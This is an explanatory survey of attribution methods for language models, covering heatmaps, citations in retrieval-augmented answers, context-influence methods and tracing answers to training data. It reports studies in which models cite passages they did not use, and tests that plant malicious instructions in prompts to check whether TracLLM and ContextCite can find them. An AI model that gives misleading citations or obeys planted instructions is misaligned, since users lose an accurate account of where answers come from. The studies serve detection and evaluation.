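Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that a large class of heatmap scores cannot reliably show what would happen if one feature of the input changed. A loan applicant, for instance, could not rely on such a heatmap to learn whether a higher credit score would help.

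The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

In three invented loan models, only the credit score affects the output. The applicant's credit score is 700, and the baseline is 500. By completeness, the attribution for the credit score must equal the output at 700 minus the output at 500.

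| Model | Output at 500 | Output at 690 | Output at 700 | Output at 710 | Attribution score | A slightly higher credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +1 | Helps |
| B | 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | +1 | Hurts |
| C | 3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −1 | Helps |

An applicant who sees +1 can't tell whether the bank uses model A or model B, and one who sees −1 might conclude that a higher credit score would hurt, even though model C behaves exactly like A around 700.

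The proof generalises this trick. It starts with any behaviour near the applicant's value, then bends the function at points further from that value until the attribution score reaches any chosen number. Two models with opposite behaviour near the applicant's value can therefore have the same score. This works only if at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about and the class of possible models includes such bent functions. Straight lines joined at corners are sufficient, and ordinary neural networks can represent them.

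Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any rule that uses the score to choose between two possible behaviours, such as "helps" and "hurts":

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule recognises the first behaviour, and specificity is the probability that it recognises the second. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so their sum is also 1.

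The theorem means that, without further knowledge of the model, the score alone is not guaranteed to be more accurate than a coin toss. Heatmaps of real models may be wrong less than half the time, because real models may be better behaved than the worst case. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in the average case. For a family of very simple formulas and a suitable baseline, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

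They then trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting which direction was better and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. Changing the baseline from zero to each feature's minimum generally helped Integrated Gradients, but often not enough to beat guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

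These networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the percentages don't transfer to one. The argument still applies to the extent that a language model meets its assumptions.

### What escapes the theorem

Plain gradients avoid this problem if the change is small enough. At 700, the slopes of the three loan models are +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, which correctly distinguish B from the other two. Every method also gives the right answer if the model is a simple weighted sum.

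The theorem doesn't cover attention weights or single deletion, because they aren't complete. It also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, where, as Nguyen observes, switching between experts breaks completeness. But being outside the theorem doesn't make these methods reliable. LIME isn't complete either, and it failed on Bilodeau and colleagues' images.

The theorem assumes inputs that can vary continuously, as embeddings can. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for inputs with more than a few separate values, but a document that is either present or absent has only two. Yet Integrated Gradients still gave identical scores for the three refund formulas, even though removing a document had a different effect in each.

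The most useful way out is to ask the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that changes a feature at random n times and reports an effect if the output ever moves. It raises no false alarms, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is the size of the range to be searched, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs find the effect 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

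Many questions about a prompt take much less work to answer. The company can remove the returns policy and run the model again to see whether the refund answer depends on it. It can change "30" to "14" in both documents to see whether the model copies the number. Macar and colleagues tested for bias in the same way, by changing only the name on a résumé.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People can only test directly for a shortcut they already suspect. For example, a bank worried about gender bias can test for it by changing the gender in an application. A heatmap would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, because it covers the whole input and doesn't require a guess about what to look for.

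The evidence for this use is discouraging. Nguyen cites a 2022 paper by Julius Adebayo, Michael Muelly and colleagues, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. A spurious correlation is a pattern that helped in training but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

The experiments with planted cues by Bastings and colleagues don't settle how reliable heatmaps are, because the testers knew which tokens to look for. Suppose a model marks complaints as urgent if the order number begins with 7, because in the training data those orders came from one badly run warehouse. A manager who already suspects the warehouse will notice a highlighted 7 at once, but anyone else could easily overlook it among the many coloured words. If the model had instead learned to treat long complaints as urgent, there would be no particular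 word to highlight. Developers can also train a model so that its heatmaps mislead.

The cause of even an ordinary mistake is hard to find. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* used AttnLRP to explain failures by small Qwen3 models, comparing the first wrong token with an alternative that would have led to a correct result. Four language models each proposed which token was the first wrong one, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

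| Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about a fifth of the 926 failures therefore reached the heatmap stage. Looser criteria would have admitted more, but would have made it less certain that the chosen token was the one that mattered. The heatmaps were informative for only some of the usable cases. The paper concludes that the method is "not universally applicable", which is a fair summary. The study was careful and used realistic tasks, but it covered only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

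### Where heatmaps have worked

Heatmaps have been most reliable when a few parts of the input decided the output, as in some of the tests with planted tokens and short factual questions. In Yona and Greenfeld's experiments with pairs of photos, where only one photo determined the label, the trained network's heatmaps highlighted that photo.

Heatmaps are also likely to be more reliable for a short output, such as "30", than for a page of advice. Huang and Chan note that noise can build up when a gradient method has to cover many generated tokens. It also helps to have a specific alternative to compare against, as when the question is why the model answered "30" rather than "14".

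In all the successful cases, the researchers could check the heatmap against either a cue they had planted or a change in the model's output. A company can do the same with a long staff handbook. It can use a heatmap to find the few passages that seem to matter for the refund answer, change the number in those passages and run the model again. If the answer changes to the new number, the model was using those passages. If it stays at "30 days", the model has another source for the number.

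## Can an answer be traced to the passages the model was given?

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. A customer who asks about refunds might then see "30 days" next to a highlighted line from the returns policy. There are three ways to choose which line to highlight, and the result looks the same on the screen.

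| Score | How it comes about | Likely result if the model answered "30 days" from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The model writes a marker such as [1] along with its answer | [1], pointing to the policy |
| Support score, also called groundedness | A second model reads the passage and the statement, and judges whether one backs up the other | High, because the policy does state 30 days |
| Influence score | Software removes passages and measures how much less likely the answer becomes | Low |

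Only the influence score depends on what the model does with the passage. Most published figures on citation quality, however, measure support.

### Citation recall and precision

The standard way to score citations comes from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has a model answer questions from 100-word passages and cite them. A second model then judges whether the cited passages imply each sentence. The two scores are

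citation recall = fully supported sentences / all sentences

citation precision = citations that count / all citations

A citation counts only if its sentence is fully supported and the citation is relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. If two passages each support the sentence, both citations count, since people often cite more than one source for an important claim.

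Suppose the assistant gives the customer a longer answer:

| Sentence | Cited documents | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return the product within 30 days." | Policy, handbook | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| "The period starts on delivery." | Policy | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Please include the receipt." | Handbook | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "We also refund the shipping costs." | Policy | No | 0 of 1 |

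Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 80%. Without the last sentence, both scores would be 100%. They would still be 100% if the model had ignored both documents, because many shops have the same three rules and the model could have learned them in training.

Gao and colleagues' results show that the scores depend little on how a model uses its sources. On a set of factual questions, ChatGPT had a recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. When the researchers had it write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best recall, the scores rose to 84.8% and 81.6%, although the model was the same and its answers were no more accurate.

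ChatGPT also scored almost as high for correctness on these questions without any passages (38.3) as it did with five (40.4), so it may have learned many of the answers in training. When the software added a matching passage to each sentence afterwards, recall and precision were both only 26.7%. Low scores can therefore reveal some citations added after the answer was written, but others may still score high.

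*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) contains an even clearer example. Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations, which had a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%. The researchers then deleted the citations and had a much smaller model, an adapted Granite-3.2-8B, add new ones. These had a recall of 54.8% and a precision of 65.9%, and the combined score was nearly the same (59.8 versus 59.7). The small model didn't write the answers, so its citations can't be a record of how Llama arrived at them.

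All these figures come from laboratory tests. For products, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites a 2023 study of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported roughly half of the sentences. Search products have changed a great deal since then, so that number is a poor guide to current ones.

### Citations added after the fact

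*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. It calls a citation "post-rationalized" if the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees.

They tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained specifically for answering from documents. After it answered a question with citations, they added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. In the refund case, this would be like adding "30 days" to the company's parking rules and checking whether the assistant now cites those rules for its refund period.

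| Document that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model often cited documents just because they contained the right words, but Wallat and colleagues overstate this when they conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. The 57% is a share of the documents they had altered, and ordinary documents rarely end with a stray phrase that happens to be the answer. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory. The document with the real information could still be in the prompt, so the model may have taken the answer from there and cited the altered document as well.

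van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to find out what makes it write a citation. They gave it one-sentence documents such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital. Then they replaced the document with an irrelevant one and swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs. Much of the decision to cite depended on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest factors.

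They also found that strengthening certain parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out and hardly affected whether its answers were correct. This supports their view that answering and deciding whether to cite can happen in parallel inside the model. But this result comes from one model on a very simple task. When questions required several documents, the same intervention raised the share of completely correct citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

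### How often a cited answer comes from memory

Abbas and colleagues ran a more direct test, which a company could use on its staff handbook. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

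| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as among the other answers. The presence of a citation therefore doesn't help readers tell which answers came from memory.

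The percentages depend on how believable the false number is. When Abbas and colleagues changed a date by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they changed it by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally reads the date from the passage might reject one that is obviously wrong, and the test would then count its answer as coming from memory.

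The test can also err in the other direction. A model that follows a passage saying "14 days" might still have relied on memory when the passage said "30 days" and memory agreed. The rates show how often a model answers from memory when the passage contradicts it, which can differ from how often memory supplied the original answer.

Small oversights matter in this kind of experiment. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. The rates fell by roughly half once they fixed this and dropped questions that contained the number.

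They then tested whether support scores could identify which answers came from the model's memory rather than the passages. They used the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For all six models, the support checker's AUROC was indistinguishable from guessing.

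Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary documents. If the policy states 30 days, checking that it supports the answer can't show whether the model used it. But their experiment is weak evidence for the argument, because the support checker was given the altered passages. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, none of the passages cited for the 35 remembered numbers still contained the number. A good checker should have flagged those citations as unsupported, so the result is partly due to the checker's errors.

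### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, leave the model's own citations aside and estimate which parts of the prompt influenced an answer. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the documents into sources, usually single sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, so that each source has a 50% chance of staying.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would give its original answer with what is left.
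4. Convert p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and are therefore easier to fit with a straight line than a probability between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and fit the formula

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where v_i is 1 if source i was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight w_i is the influence score of source i. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

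When documents contain the same information, random removal measures their influence better than removing one document at a time. With the earlier refund probabilities, removing one document lowers the log-odds of "30" by only 0.14 for the policy and 0.21 for the handbook. Fitting the formula without the penalty to all four combinations of the two documents gives weights of 0.90 for the policy and 0.96 for the handbook, which makes the influence of both clear.

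The formula still can't express that either document alone is enough. It predicts a probability of 0.54 without either document, but the real value is 0.45. More copies also make the method less reliable. If five documents all state the refund period, only one random selection in 32 leaves out all five, so the software may never test a case where the answer becomes unlikely.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention, gradients, text similarity and single deletion at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the answer's probability. Attention nearly matched ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi-3. Like LIME, ContextCite has a built-in advantage in deletion tests.

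When a model misreads a passage, an influence score can help identify that passage, while a support score can only show that the answer is unsupported. Suppose a policy says "30 days for unopened products" and the model tells a customer that she can return an opened one. No passage supports that answer, but ContextCite could still identify the sentence the model misunderstood. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in documents as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

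ContextCite is much less useful for recognising answers from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such an answer to get no attribution to the documents, and in a clear case it should. But when Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.507, no better than guessing. If the model already knows the refund period, it can still give it after the written copies of the policy are removed from the prompt. Removing them therefore has little effect on the answer, whether the model originally used those copies or its memory.

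Abbas and colleagues found that the best signal was how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number, with an average AUROC of 0.79. But this signal mostly shows whether the model already knew the number. The same Qwen model could produce 220 of the answers without the passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of those cases. Even at the best setting, only 45% of the warnings from a detector based on this signal would be correct.

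### Searching long documents with TracLLM

The number of runs needed for good influence scores rises quickly with the number of passages, and an assistant may have to read hundreds, so *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches in stages. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it divides them into eight groups of 25, estimates how much each group contributes to the answer and keeps the five that contribute most. It then splits each of those in half, keeps the top five of the ten new groups, and repeats until each group contains a single passage. This takes six rounds, each with at most ten groups to compare.

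The groups are usually scored with Shapley values, which average each group's contribution over the different orders in which groups can be added to the prompt. If the answer is "You can return it until 2 April", the 30-day rule contributes little until the purchase date is also in the prompt. Averaging over all orders dilutes the rule's effect, so Wang and colleagues' TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. This makes passages that work together easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect, so they are useful for ranking passages and not for measuring each one's share of that effect.

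To test the method, Wang and colleagues hid malicious texts in the prompt, which made Llama-3.1-8B give a wrong answer, and then checked whether it and other methods could find those texts. In one test, they inserted an instruction to give the wrong answer at five random places in long stories averaging about 18,000 words. In another, they planted five false texts for each question in a database from which the software retrieved 50 texts. Precision is the share of selected passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method selected.

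| Method | Stories: precision / recall | Seconds | Database: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own citations | 0.25 / 0.22 | 3 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 1 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.21 / 0.18 | 464 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 33 |
| ContextCite | 0.78 / 0.69 | 648 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 180 |
| One passage alone | 0.95 / 0.83 | 5 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 / 0.84 | 645 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144 |

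TracLLM ranked first, but the much simpler method in the row above was almost as good and over a hundred times faster on the stories. It gives the model one passage at a time and checks how likely that passage alone makes the answer. This test favours the simpler method because each planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. The method would work less well on the 2 April example, where no single passage gives the date. Removing one passage at a time did badly because four other copies of the planted text remained.

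Planted attacks are also easy test cases, because they strongly affect the output and the testers know exactly where they are. Finding which of several ordinary paragraphs shaped a cautious piece of advice is probably harder.

Tracing influence is most useful when a passage supports the answer but is wrong. Wang and colleagues recount that Google's AI Overviews once advised people to add glue to pizza sauce because a joke from Reddit was among the model's sources. A support checker could have marked the advice as supported, since the joke did recommend glue. TracLLM can identify the joke so that developers can remove it.

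### When the provider returns only text

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many providers don't reveal. In August 2026, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues published a method that works with text alone, in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a small network to give real pairs a lower score, called energy, than mismatched ones. A second network then learns to choose the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the answer, leaving only those that fit it badly.

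Training the new method, ESCI, takes about 20,000 requests to the original model, but explaining a prompt afterwards takes none. A version of LIME that also works without probabilities uses up to 1,000 requests per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer requests in total after 20 prompts. The drawback is that ESCI learns which sentences usually go together and doesn't test the model on the prompt it is explaining, so Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal.

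They tested it on short biographies that a model had to write from a list of facts. For each sentence of a biography, they ran the model again, once with only the chosen facts and once without them, and measured how far the new text implied the original sentence. A high value is good in the first column and a low value in the second. (They call the second measure "comprehensiveness", though in the earlier deletion tests a high comprehensiveness was good.)

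| Facts chosen by | With only these facts | Without these facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, asked about its own output | 0.523 | 0.457 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 |

ESCI did clearly better than random choice, and the gap between its two values was larger than the gap for Llama's own explanation. With a second model, Gemma-2-9B, the model's own explanation had the larger gap, 0.289 compared with 0.228 for ESCI.

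Removing the facts that ESCI chose lowered the score only to 0.512. Rezaee and colleagues explain that a model can still write a plausible text from what it learned in training. This is quite possible for biographies, and ContextCite has the same problem when a model answers from memory. But memory probably doesn't fully explain the score. The model that judged the texts normally has a "neutral" option for a text that neither implies nor contradicts a sentence. Rezaee and colleagues removed this option, so a biography that omits the fact can get a score near the middle.

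Another measurement also suggests that ESCI missed some relevant facts. It rescales the log-probability of the original sentence so that an empty prompt scores 0 and the full prompt scores 1, which subtracts what the model can do from memory alone. The score was 0.534 after removing the facts ESCI selected, but only 0.197 after removing the facts that shared words with the sentence. Word matching may have removed more facts at once, but the lower score still shows that the sentences depended heavily on the prompt.

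### Following a claim through several steps

Some systems write intermediate texts before the final answer. They might summarise each document, combine the summaries and then answer from the combined summary. A citation to that summary would do little to help a customer who wants to see the policy itself.

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* traces a claim back through these texts. It starts with a map in which arrows link each text to the texts produced from it. Software divides the final answer into claims. For each claim, a language model reads the texts that went directly into the answer, selects the relevant sentences and judges whether they fully support the claim. If they do, VeriTrail repeats the check on the inputs of the texts that contained the evidence, until it reaches the original documents.

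In one of Microsoft's examples, the final answer includes the claim that legislators have tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. VeriTrail finds support for this claim in an intermediate answer about a proposed cap on insulin prices in North Carolina, then in a report on the topic, then in a short description of the state's General Assembly, and finally in a news article that quotes someone talking about the bill.

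VeriTrail labels another claim in the final answer "Not Fully Supported". The claim is that problems with repairing electric car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China, but according to the text the answer was based on, such problems only "may also contribute". In case it missed something, VeriTrail goes back one more step and checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, including those without evidence. When it again finds too little support, it stops and places the error in the final answer. The user can set how many consecutive failed checks end the search.

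Microsoft tested VeriTrail on summaries of novels and on questions about large collections of news articles, with more than 100,000 tokens of source material. One of the datasets had an average of 114,368 texts per process. VeriTrail detected unsupported claims better than methods that compare the final answer directly with the sources, including long-context models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The one exception was with a Mistral model, where VeriTrail came first on only one of two accuracy measures. Microsoft uses VeriTrail only for research and doesn't sell it.

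The arrows come from a record of what the system did, so they reliably show which texts each step received. The trail of evidence, however, is based on judgements about whether one text supports another. Suppose a system summarises the returns policy correctly, but the model that writes the final answer produces "30 days" from its training without using the summary. VeriTrail would still trace the answer through the summary to the policy. Microsoft says only that the trail helps users understand how the output "may have been derived". To find out whether it was, someone would have to change the number in the policy and run every step again.

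## Can an answer be traced to the training data?

If the assistant still answers "30 days" after someone has changed the number in every document in the prompt, the model probably learned the number in training. Its training data may contain thousands of shop pages with that refund period. To find out which pages influenced the answer, people can search the data for text that resembles it, or estimate how the answer would have changed if a particular page had counted for less during training. Searching is much faster, but only the second method estimates a page's influence on the answer.

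### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the US, publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data. Its tool OLMoTrace searches that data for passages that also occur in a model's answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this means searching 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

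1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and would stop matching if it were any longer. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. The software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a stretch, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest product and stay.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch. If there are more, pick ten at random.
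4. Merge overlapping stretches, and combine excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a search formula that scores shared words, and give the stretches with the most relevant documents the brightest colour.

The search is fast because the software has sorted the training text in advance. The index works like a dictionary with one entry for every position in the data, each containing the text from that position onwards. To find the longest match for "within 30 days of delivery", the software finds where the phrase would fall in the dictionary and compares it with the entries on either side. The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer, for answers averaging 458 tokens.

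"You can return it within 30 days" probably occurs on far more than ten pages, so OLMoTrace would show the customer a random selection of them. The pages it left out might have contributed just as much to the answer.

### What a match proves

OLMoTrace shows where the same words as the output occur in the training data, but the model may have learned the information from a page that phrases it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrongly told its readers that the tool lets them see "exactly where and how the model learned the information it's using".

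The developers' descriptions could contribute to this misunderstanding. Liu told VentureBeat that the goal was to help users understand why models respond as they do. The *OLMoTrace* paper also assumes, as a rule of thumb, that documents with matching text are likely to have influenced the response. This is plausible for a long, unusual passage, but not for a common phrase about refunds.

Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, so a long piece of code matches only in short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but much worse on snippets of more than 15.

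*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found little copying from the training data overall. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. A decision of a few words has little text to match, so the 1% doesn't show that the training data had little effect on the decision.

Matches are still useful for finding bad training data. According to Liu, the institute used OLMoTrace to discover that some of the data for the last stage of OLMo 2's training "was not good". Developers can remove such data without proving that it caused a particular answer.

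### Estimating the effect of one document

Influence functions start from the question of how a model would have turned out if one document had counted slightly more or less in training. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the average loss, L, which is high when the model considers the text of a document improbable. If document z_m gets some extra weight ε, the best weights are

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z_m, θ)

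where N is the number of documents. Setting ε to −1/N removes the document. Retraining a large model for every document would be impossibly expensive, so influence functions calculate only how quickly an output f starts to change as ε moves away from 0:

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ)

Here f could be the log-probability of "30". Its gradient, ∇f, contains one slope for each weight and shows which changes to the weights would make "30" more likely. The gradient of the loss does the same for the document's text. If training on the document changes the weights in a way that also makes "30" more likely, the influence is positive. The Hessian, H, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, allows larger changes in directions where the loss is flat, because moving the weights that way does little harm to predictions on other documents.

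Suppose a model consists of a single number θ, its prediction of the refund period, and trains on four pages that give 14, 30, 30 and 30 days. With half the squared error as the loss, the best θ is the average, 26. The loss on the 14-day page has a slope of 12 there and H is 1, so the page's influence on θ is −12. Removing the page (ε = −1/4) should therefore raise θ by 3, to 29. The average of the remaining pages is actually 30. The estimate is too low because it assumes that θ changes in a straight line as the page's weight is reduced, while the real change follows a curve. This error shrinks with millions of pages, because removing one changes θ much less.

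### Making the formula work for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 64 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied an approximation called EK-FAC to Anthropic research models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and approximates the full table of each layer's curvature with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this replaces 10 quadrillion entries with 200 million. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature in the main directions of these tables. Grosse and colleagues covered only the feed-forward layers, so they missed any influence that works through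 attention.

They also needed a gradient for each training passage. Calculating them all would take as much computing as training the model again, and without a shortcut they would have to do it for every question. In some experiments, they considered only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question and answer. In others, they scanned at least 10 million passages without this filter, using each gradient for many questions. Like OLMoTrace, selecting by shared words leaves out passages that influenced the model but used different words.

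TRAK, a method developed at MIT by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), simplifies the model instead. It approximates the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. It then compresses each gradient with a random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another, and calculates influence in this simplified model. Finally, it averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero.

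### Why the estimates may be wrong

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it. Neither is true of language models. Developers usually stop training earlier, and many different sets of weights can work equally well, so H may have no inverse.

Grosse and colleagues solve this by replacing H with a similar table that always has an inverse once they add a small constant to its diagonal. But the score then answers a narrower question. It estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit the document while keeping it close to its current state, rather than what would happen if someone trained a new model without the document. When they tested EK-FAC on the narrower question, it did about as well as a much slower method. They say they didn't test how well that question captures what happens in training,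 and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside the model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions did poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had finished, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in the weights doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour.

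### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues test influence scores by checking how well they predict the outputs of models trained on only part of the data. To calculate their linear datamodeling score, they draw random subsets of the training data and predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its documents. They then train new models on the subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

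Suppose the training data consists of four pages. A and B are near copies of a shop's returns page, C is a guide to refunds and D is a recipe. An attribution method gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 for the answer "30" (all numbers are invented).

| Pages used for training | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual logit of "30" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
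| A and C | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| B and C | 1.3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| A and D | 0.9 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 5 | 1.1 | 5 |

The ranks differ by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. For m subsets with rank differences d, the correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24) = 0.7

The method fails on the first row because it adds the scores of two near copies. A model already trained on A learns little from B, just as the second refund document in a prompt adds little to the first.

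Park and colleagues tested TRAK using 100 subsets, each with half the training data. They trained five models on each subset because two training runs on identical data can produce different models. On image classifiers and a small BERT model, TRAK predicted the outputs about as well as a method that trains thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

A high score shows that a method can predict the effect of leaving out half the data at once, but it is weaker evidence that the top-ranked document mattered most. Training a large language model 500 times is not feasible, so researchers have to test attribution for these models in other ways.

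### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared documents that state a fact with documents that influence the model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They took 5,415 facts, such as the country Carleton College is in, and searched the whole collection for the passages behind each.

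For every fact, the researchers checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated it. To measure the influence of one of these passages, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They call this a tail-patch test.

| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
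|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Support and influence also differ in the training data. TrackStar, the researchers' own influence method, found far fewer passages that stated the facts than BM25 did, but its passages had more than twice the effect. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, those known to state a fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%.

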